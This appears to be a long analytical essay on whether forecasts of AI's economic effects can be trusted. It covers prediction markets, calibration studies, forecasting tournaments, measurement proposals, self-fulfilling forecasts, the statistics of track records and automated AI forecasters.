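The proposal calls Polymarket's existing AI questions coarse, citing one on which company will have the best AI model by the end of June. A trader can make money on that question by following the rankings closely, and the answer reveals almost nothing about jobs or growth. The proposal suggests contracts on particular benchmarks instead, or on whether a robot can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

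Most of the money on the large exchanges is bet on subjects other than AI's economic and scientific effects. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that sport made up 81% of monthly volume on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, where traders had also staked $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* argues that the bets on offer best match the information readers want in risk monitoring, with questions such as whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in a year. Questions about employment by occupation might interest many readers, but so far they probably interest few gamblers.

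A forecasting contest is the nearest existing substitute. In a comment on the proposal, a Metaculus employee pointed to the site's Labor Automation Tournament, which covers employment and wages by occupation. The tournament offers $35,000 in prizes, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and Metaculus also pays a team of its best forecasters to take part. Participants can win money but don't risk any of their own.

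### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published the largest check so far of whether such platforms can be trusted. Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subject areas over ten years, with horizons from a few hours to several years. According to the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, events happened about as often as the probabilities implied, across platforms and subjects.

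According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen. This is encouraging, but a quarter of a month-long contract is only about a week, so the finding doesn't establish that a five-year contract on jobs would be calibrated after 15 months.

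The study also found that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for events involving elections. Readers might therefore want to adjust the price of an AI contract downward. But it would be a mistake to do this automatically, since technology covers far more than AI, and participants in the AI Digest survey for 2025 underestimated revenue and several benchmarks.

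Specialised statistics may also be harder for markets to forecast than elections or interest rates. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, point out that traders are self-selected and usually know little epidemiology. People who bet on bookkeeping employment could also be self-selected and know little about the subject.

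### Whether the money matters

Gilead's results are some evidence against the argument that financial stakes make forecasters careful. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi risk real money, while Manifold uses play money and Metaculus awards points, yet forecasts on all four were well calibrated.

*Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes a bet between Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has run play-money markets for 25 years, and the economist Justin Wolfers. Wolfers wagered a bottle of wine that real-money markets would be more accurate than play-money ones. They compared one market of each kind on more than 200 American football games, in a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters. The play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. Servan-Schreiber's later play-money market also beat two real-money rivals on four political events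 in 2016 and 2017, by 16% and 17% on average.

A difference of two places among nearly 2,000 is close to a tie, four events are very few, and Servan-Schreiber earns a living from markets of this kind. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites analysis showing that cash does improve accuracy on questions outside sport, which include those about AI. Still, it's hard to argue that a forecast is worthless unless the forecaster can lose money. On economic questions, Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that superforecasters beat Polymarket, and that a weighted combination of 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket beat both. This supports using both markets and panels more than it supports choosing between them.

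### Long waits, thin trading and loose wording

Money in a long contract can't earn interest elsewhere. Suppose the bookkeeping contract costs 40 cents and has three years to run, and government bonds pay 4% a year. The 40 cents would grow to 45 cents in bonds, so buying makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 45%. Betting against the event costs 60 cents, which would grow to 67 cents in bonds, so that bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below about 33%. Anyone in between has no reason to trade, so the price could stay at 40 cents even if every informed person put the chance at 35%. With five years to run, the range in which neither bet makes sense widens to between 27% and 49%.

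An exchange could close the gap by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders can also sell before the contract ends, but only if someone is willing to buy, which is again a problem when trading is thin. Subsidies should help, although the likeliest sponsors are AI companies and other firms with a large interest in the answer. Sponsors wouldn't set the prices, but their employees might know things that other traders don't, and Fradkin and Karger are considering barring staff of the leading AI companies. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Norwegian investigation into a surge of bets on the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, hours before the announcement. Trades like that make the price more accurate, but they also drive away traders who suspect they are betting against an insider.

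When money depends on a question's exact wording, people also look for gaps in it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that the platforms cover few questions and that people constantly game the resolution criteria. Alexander would rather consult AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Fradkin and Karger's fallback sources, worked examples of settlement and independent reviewers are meant to leave fewer gaps. The rules would also have to specify which version of a revised statistic counts.

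However a contract on bookkeeping jobs is worded, its price would reflect recessions, trade policy and outsourcing as well as AI. The proposal's defence is that a student choosing a career needs to know whether the jobs will exist, whatever the cause. The proposal also includes comparing contracts on AI capabilities with contracts on jobs. Prices that implied rapid progress in AI but little change in employment would show that traders doubted the link between the two. Researchers could also check whether the price of the bookkeeping contract moves on the day a company releases a much better model, provided enough people are trading for the price to move.

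## The case for better measurement instead of forecasts

Checking a forecast means finding out what happened, and for AI that can be surprisingly hard. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag (2026) found that estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. Some researchers think it makes little sense to predict 2030 when economists can't agree on the present. They would rather measure what AI is doing now and prepare for several possible outcomes.

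In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Newport writes, "Enough of the predictions." Newport was responding to the educator Sal Khan, who had written that AI would displace more workers than many people realise. Khan's evidence included a remark that AI agents could replace 80% of one company's call-centre staff. Newport thought this far too weak to support a claim about the whole economy.

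In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI affects the economy only after companies have turned a new capability into products, people have learned to use them, and organisations have changed how they work. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. Each step in AI's adoption depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's social effects to be much harder to predict than its technical progress.

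*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* offers some evidence. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor consider his technical predictions very accurate but think his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

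They conclude that governments should aim for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They favour policies that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems and more technical expertise in government. One example, from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, is screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully, which would make biological attacks harder whether or not the attackers used AI. They admit that governments have done little of this, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and restricting a few AI companies is simpler.

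*Predicting AI's Impact on Work*, by Manning at the research organisation GovAI, examines the studies that economists use to estimate which jobs AI will change. In some, experts read descriptions of tasks and judge whether AI could help. In others, researchers give AI to a random group of workers and measure how much faster they become. Neither method can predict wages or employment. If AI makes copy editors faster, they may earn more by taking on more assignments, or less because the price of each assignment falls. The result depends on how much more editing customers buy at the lower price. The experiments don't measure that, how many employers will adopt AI, or what future AI systems will be able to do.

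Manning still wants researchers to try to predict AI's effects. He proposes much larger experiments, and comparisons between companies that get a new AI system early and those that get it late. He also warns that if AI's effects arrive unusually quickly, governments that only react to them may be too slow.

### What the economists asked for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement on AI and the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. In the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Cunningham compares the situation to driving in fog. Within days the statement was approaching 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

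The statement's first point is that "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as higher living standards. The third is a call for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

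The first two points are forecasts, but nobody could score them because they use only "may" and "could" and give no measure or probability. Daron Acemoglu, in whose model AI adds at most 0.71% to productivity over ten years, could therefore sign the same text as Korinek, who has a scenario in which the US economy grows by 15.4% in 2030. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the organisers' decision to keep the statement short and vague. Vague wording is sensible in an appeal, but it hides the disagreement that a registered forecast would expose.

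Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, interprets the statement as a demand for the means to see clearly. But the signatories also want policymakers to steer AI, and John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. Korinek argues that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, so anyone who waits for certainty will be too late. Much of the case for acting now depends on this claim, which is itself a forecast.

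Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, has a more detailed plan with eleven steps, most of which build on surveys and records the US government already has. The Census Bureau would ask businesses about AI every year in its large annual survey, and add workers' occupations to its quarterly employment data. It would also link companies' answers about AI to their employment records, to show whether companies that use AI hire differently. AI companies would share data on their business customers under strict privacy rules.

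Some governments are already moving toward better measurement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* describes a new body, run jointly by two ministries, that will produce data and analysis on productivity, jobs and growth. Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee included recommendations on both data and scenario planning.

### False confidence

A probability of 14% looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, such as car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Forecasters of economic growth have more evidence, since growth has a long record, but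 that record includes no period in which machines outperformed people at most tasks.

Gilead's study of a million forecasts on prediction platforms found that judgement can still produce well-calibrated probabilities. Good forecasts also include a measure of uncertainty, such as the wide ranges that the economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave for 2050. The danger is greater when people quote a single figure without its range, or when nobody will score the forecast.

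Statistics can give false confidence too. Someone who saw only the 9% figure or only the 78% figure would have felt sure about how many businesses used AI. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI. The measures differed most for the jobs that people most often consider at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

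Governments that prepare for several outcomes still have to judge how likely each one is, because they must decide how much to spend on each. Narayanan and Kapoor's own case for resilience depends partly on such a judgement. They argue that restricting the best AI models would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models will soon catch up. If downloadable models fell several years behind, restrictions would look more attractive.

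### Leaving out what matters

People who write forecasting questions need clear outcomes, so they tend to choose narrow ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Metaculus question about when machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans, whose criteria involve exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95% chance by 2040, but a high exam score doesn't show that AI can do a lawyer's or an engineer's job. A reader who sees only the title and the 95% will think the forecasters predicted something much bigger.

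This seems the strongest objection to forecasting, and it also applies to LEAP's narrow investment question. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking several questions about the same subject, though that takes more of the forecasters' time. LEAP also asks about life satisfaction and AI companionship, so scored questions don't have to be about exams and money.

Better measurement doesn't remove this bias, because statisticians also have to choose what to count, and one who expects AI to reduce hiring will collect different data from one who expects layoffs. A reader commenting on the Economic Innovation Group's announcement of Goldschlag's plan pointed out that companies can cut junior jobs without laying anyone off, by never advertising them. Goldschlag proposes, among other steps, asking employers how many workers they hired or laid off because of AI, and such a company could truthfully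 answer "none" to both. His proposed figures on hiring by occupation would be more likely to show the change.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can help cause the outcome it predicts. If students read that bookkeeping jobs will disappear, fewer will train as bookkeepers. In a Gallup survey cited by Goldschlag, 42% of bachelor's degree students said AI had made them think a "fair amount" about their choice of subject.

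Suppose employment in bookkeeping would fall by 10% if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point of predicted decline puts off enough students to reduce employment by another 0.3 points. A forecast of 10% would then produce a fall of 13%. A forecaster who allows for this influence can still be right, by finding the forecast *f* that matches its own result:

*f* = 10 + 0.3*f*, so *f* = 10 / 0.7 = 14.3%

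A forecast that bookkeepers' pay will fall might cause it to rise. If the forecast discourages students from entering the field, bookkeepers will be scarcer and may earn more.

Forecasters can also help make their predictions come true through their own work. In December 2025, Brynjolfsson predicted that 2026 would bring "AI economic dashboards" with monthly figures on jobs (Lynch, *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*, 2025). In June 2026, his own laboratory launched a project of this kind (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). He was at least partly right, but the result is weak evidence of his foresight because he was in a position to make it happen.

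*AI 2027* may help to make its own forecast wrong. Its story ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read it, including US Vice President Vance. In 2026, its authors published a plan under which the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. If governments followed this advice, the scenario's dates would be wrong partly because people had taken them seriously, and its low pace multiplier would make a successful warning look like a bad forecast. The scenario could also speed up AI development, since a government that expects a rival to build superintelligence soon has a reason to hurry.

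With some warnings, no single probability can be right. Suppose a government will act to prevent mass layoffs only if a trusted forecaster puts their chance above 50%. The true chance is 80% without action and 10% with it. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 80%. The solution is to publish both the chance without action and the chance with it.

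A registration should therefore give separate forecasts with and without the likely response to them, and define that response precisely enough that anyone can tell whether it happened. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, as with Karger and colleagues' scenarios. The forecaster should also disclose any power they have over the outcome, and name data that would show the forecast's influence, such as enrolment on bookkeeping courses.

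When a forecast isn't meant as a warning, its author can keep the text secret until the deadline so that students and investors can't react to it. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the text in advance lets readers confirm later that nobody changed the wording. The author would also have to commit to revealing every forecast, including those that turn out wrong.

### What the sceptics have predicted

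In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to Scott Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, which makes the first prediction look doubtful. But Narayanan and Kapoor gave no deadline, didn't define "meaningfully", and were comparing AI with teams of people using simple software, so they could still argue that they were right.

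In late 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in Asterisk. All five thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. No outcome could prove either statement wrong, because calling something possible or unsurprising doesn't give its probability. A scorable version might give a 60% chance that the best public AI agent will fail at least one in 100 attempts to book a specified flight on an airline's ordinary website.

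The five were more definite about early 2029, when they thought the world would "probably" still look basically as it did in 2025. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. If both sides expect much the same world until 2029, scoring their predictions for those years won't show whose view of the longer term is right. The authors are therefore working together on metrics that could distinguish the two views earlier.

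### Why measurement needs forecasts

The plan for shared metrics depends on both sides first working out what they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that predictions are of little use if nobody can resolve them, but new data are also less useful if nobody has predicted what they would show.

Lichtenberg reports that Brynjolfsson's dashboard, which covers 4.6 million people, shows employment falling by more than 4% a year among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. AI may be replacing these workers. But Goldschlag cites two studies that found the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, and another that found companies' remote-work policies predict the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. People who hold either view can explain next year's figure.

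Registered forecasts would make that harder. People who blame AI for the decline in junior hiring could predict that it will fall faster at companies that adopt AI than at companies with the same remote-work policy that don't, while people who blame remote work could predict no difference. To settle the question, researchers would need to know which companies use AI, whom they hire and where their employees work, which makes Goldschlag's proposal to link companies' AI use to their employment records especially valuable. The forecasts would help researchers choose what to measure even if they were wrong, so their unreliability is a better argument against using them for planning than against recording them.

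Surveys can also collect measurements and forecasts together. Researchers working with central banks asked executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about AI. According to Goldschlag, about 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40% expected none over the next three. If the researchers ask the same firms again three years later, they can check those expectations against what the firms report.

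## Does accuracy on short questions tell us about the large ones?

Researchers can check a company's three-year expectations after three years, but people need to decide which economists to believe about 2050 well before then. LEAP's organisers hope that accuracy on early questions will show whose views on the later ones deserve weight. If accuracy doesn't carry over, scoring will still expose careless forecasters, but it won't help a government choose which account of the 2040s to plan for.

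One reason for doubt is that forecasters get little practice on long questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that nobody can go through many rounds of predicting, checking and improving when each round takes decades. Short questions may also teach forecasters bad habits for long ones, such as expecting things to change slowly, which works well over three months but may not over twenty years.

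### The first records

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best score was then about 7%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by mid-2022 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly bold. By early July 2022, a Google model had reached 50.3%.

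Part of the problem was that Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecaster's range could be. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above it.

Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH this time, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Two results can't establish anyone's skill, but readers could also check Steinhardt's published reasoning. Most of the expected sources of improvement had appeared, though Steinhardt had forgotten that later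 models would train on more data. A forecaster who gets the causes right seems more likely to succeed again than one who gets the number right by luck.

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, had 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

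On Metaculus's version of the log score, higher is better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 across all the site's numerical questions. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. That is mildly encouraging, but two years is short. Some of the measures also had little to do with AI, such as those about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run simulations.

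### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested the link between short and long questions directly. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some deadlines a few years away and others as late as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how likely each group had thought the AI results were:

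| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more, but both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. A forecaster who responded to the AI results by expecting faster progress everywhere would have done worse on the climate questions.

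Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

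The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the short questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had done well on the short questions were not consistently more or less worried than those who had done badly.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck in the short-run scores would hide a real link. If 30% of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear in the data as:

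0.25 × √0.30 = 0.14

With 169 participants, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 before researchers can confidently distinguish it from zero. The tournament's results therefore make a strong link unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The correlations also can't establish whether the more accurate forecasters are right about 2100. They only show that neither side has been clearly more accurate so far.

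In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, Epoch AI similarly found that participants who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. This may be because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters at work can forecast the scores accurately and still expect AI to take decades to replace most workers.

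### From one subject to another

A forecaster's record also has to carry over from one subject to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done better. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

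Forecasters who are good at predicting AI's capabilities may be less good at predicting its social and political effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they earned their records by taking steady trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. They can't use such trends to predict whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, or whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. One of Kokotajlo's mistaken social predictions from 2021 was that the internet would split into separate ideological versions.

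Trends can mislead even on technical questions. Naam found that extending METR's measurements gave task lengths 33 times as long as those AI managed in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A forecaster could have predicted the benchmark well and still badly overestimated how much work AI was doing at these companies.

Economic forecasts have had mixed results so far. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But people with very different views of the 2030s could have made that same forecast. On a more specific question, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

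### How long a record has to be

Imagine a forecaster who gives every event on a list a 70% chance, when such events really happen 60% of the time. How many questions would expose the error? If the questions are independent, the share of *n* events that happen will vary by luck, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Under the usual statistical test, a reader rejects the 70% claim if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors away from it. A gap of ten percentage points reaches that limit when:

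1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*) = 0.10, so *n* ≈ 81

The reader therefore needs at least about 80 questions, and even that many gives only a 50% chance of catching the error, because the observed share will be above 60% by luck about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 170 questions.

Deciding which of two forecasters is better takes even longer. If one always says 70% and the other always says 60%, their Brier scores are equal when 65% of the events happen. A reader must therefore distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 65%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, to about 370 for an even chance of telling the two rates apart.

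Few of the records on AI are nearly that long. XPT has 38 resolved questions, and eight editions of the State of AI Report produced 69. In shorter contests, the rankings change a lot from one season to the next. The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that only two of the top ten finishers in spring 2026 were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

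### Many questions about one underlying pace

These calculations assume that errors on different questions are independent, but errors on questions about AI rarely are. A better model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer security at once, and may also bring in more revenue. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability. A forecaster who misjudges how fast that capability is growing will err in the same direction on many questions.

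If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions carry only as much information as this number of independent ones:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 4.8. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 5 here. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 70% on all 100 questions could plausibly see only 30 of the events happen, or all of them. The 0.2 is an assumption, but even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 100 questions to about 17.

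How strongly XPT's four AI results favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities would imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000, so the results would favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. But perhaps any progress fast enough to win the Olympiad medal was also fast enough to produce the other three results. The chance of all four is then the chance of the medal, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the results favour the experts' view by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably somewhere between these two.

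An organiser can get more independent evidence by asking about different domains. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent ones, so ten unrelated groups of ten would count as about 36, compared with about 5 for a hundred questions about the same thing. The groups still have to be relevant to the large question. A good record on hydrogen prices is weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about AI and jobs. For economic forecasts, an organiser could ask about hiring in particular occupations, electricity prices, business investment and public opinion, and publish a separate score for each so that opposite errors don't cancel out.

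Forecasters should also all answer the same questions, because otherwise someone who happens to get easy ones will look skilled. Even then, their scores will depend on their views about the pace of AI. If progress is unexpectedly fast for three years, the optimists will beat the sceptics on nearly every benchmark, and doing so a hundred times will be little more evidence of skill than one correct forecast of the pace. Repeating the questions over many years would help, because the pace may change.

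Forecasters can also register how closely they think the outcomes are connected. For example, someone who gives, for each of five benchmarks, a value that the result has a 90% chance of staying below could also state the probability that at least four results will exceed their values. That probability would be about 1 in 2,000 if the benchmarks were independent, and 10% if they always moved together. A forecaster who writes down the smaller number and then sees four such results has evidence that the benchmarks are more closely connected than they assumed, which five separate scores wouldn't show.

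More XPT questions have deadlines in 2030, and these should show whether forecasters' accuracy over three years holds over eight. Their subjects include labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

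Governments can't always wait for those answers, and Sarma and colleagues suggest another use for short questions. Planners would agree in advance which events should make them reconsider, which doesn't depend on finding the best forecaster. For instance, if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, planners would revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

### Automated forecasters

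AI systems could build up long forecasting records much faster than people can. They can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and researchers can ask a model whose training data ends on a known date about later events that have already happened. People can't take the same test because they already know much of what happened. The model also stays the same, whereas a panelist who scores well in 2026 may think quite differently by 2036.

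On ordinary short questions, these systems have nearly caught up with the best people. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using a score based on the log rule:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability of the actual outcome / professionals' probability of it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score against the professionals was −20.0, equivalent to giving a 57% chance to an event that the professionals gave 70%. In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, the average was −1.25, equivalent to 69% against 70%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may even have been slightly better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

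To account for correlation, the organisers gave less weight to some related questions when they ranked the bots. But all the spring questions resolved within about five months, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is good for a contest like this but may fail on long questions.

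ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, shows a similar result, though its human data are weaker. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated the trend to forecast parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

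However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the first group of superforecasters answered none of the same questions as the newest models. The institute therefore adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty, and acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method.

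Good Judgment also suspects that the systems may be copying market prices. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants on the leaderboard, including the superforecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the prices they had been given, and none clearly did better. Copying a good price is sensible when there is one, but no market offers a reliable price for GDP in 2050.

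Alexander therefore asks how far the success of AI forecasters extends to other kinds of questions. Conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to employment if AI progress is rapid, are still an open problem. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there think the models have improved but are still behind the best superforecasters. Causal questions are harder to test, because nobody can rerun history without a particular policy. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test them because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

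Alexander says that the best human and automated forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If people and machines make the same mistake about how fast AI is improving, adding thousands of machine forecasts won't correct it.

Automated forecasters have done well at predicting the results of economic experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of recent studies and asked them to predict the effects without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all with results first published in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered the 862 questions from papers released since May, after its training data ended. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the measured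 outcome. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, this error would be about half a point. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time, and effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. A single trial can produce dozens of related results, so the 862 questions are closer to 21 independent tests than to 862. For the same reason, Vivalt sensibly averaged the errors within each paper before averaging across papers. A few papers account for much of the remaining error.

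Success at predicting trials doesn't seem to extend to predicting discoveries. On CUSP, a test of forecasting scientific advances in eight disciplines, six leading models often identified a plausible way for an advance to happen, but did little better than chance at judging whether it was feasible. They also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. A trial registration describes the treatment, the people and the measurements, so the model only has to estimate the size of the effect, whereas a question about a future discovery specifies much less.

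Automated forecasters could let researchers test long forecasts without waiting. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 2015, ask it thousands of questions about 2025 and score the answers the same day. They would have to keep every trace of later events out of the training data, which is difficult. The questions would also all cover the same ten years, so a model that misjudged the pace of that decade could get most of them wrong.

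## Can AI's economic effects be seen in the available statistics?

Forecasters, human or automated, can build a track record on AI's economic effects only if those effects show up in the statistics. Growth varies from year to year for many reasons besides AI, so AI could make a country noticeably richer long before economists could detect the change in national figures.

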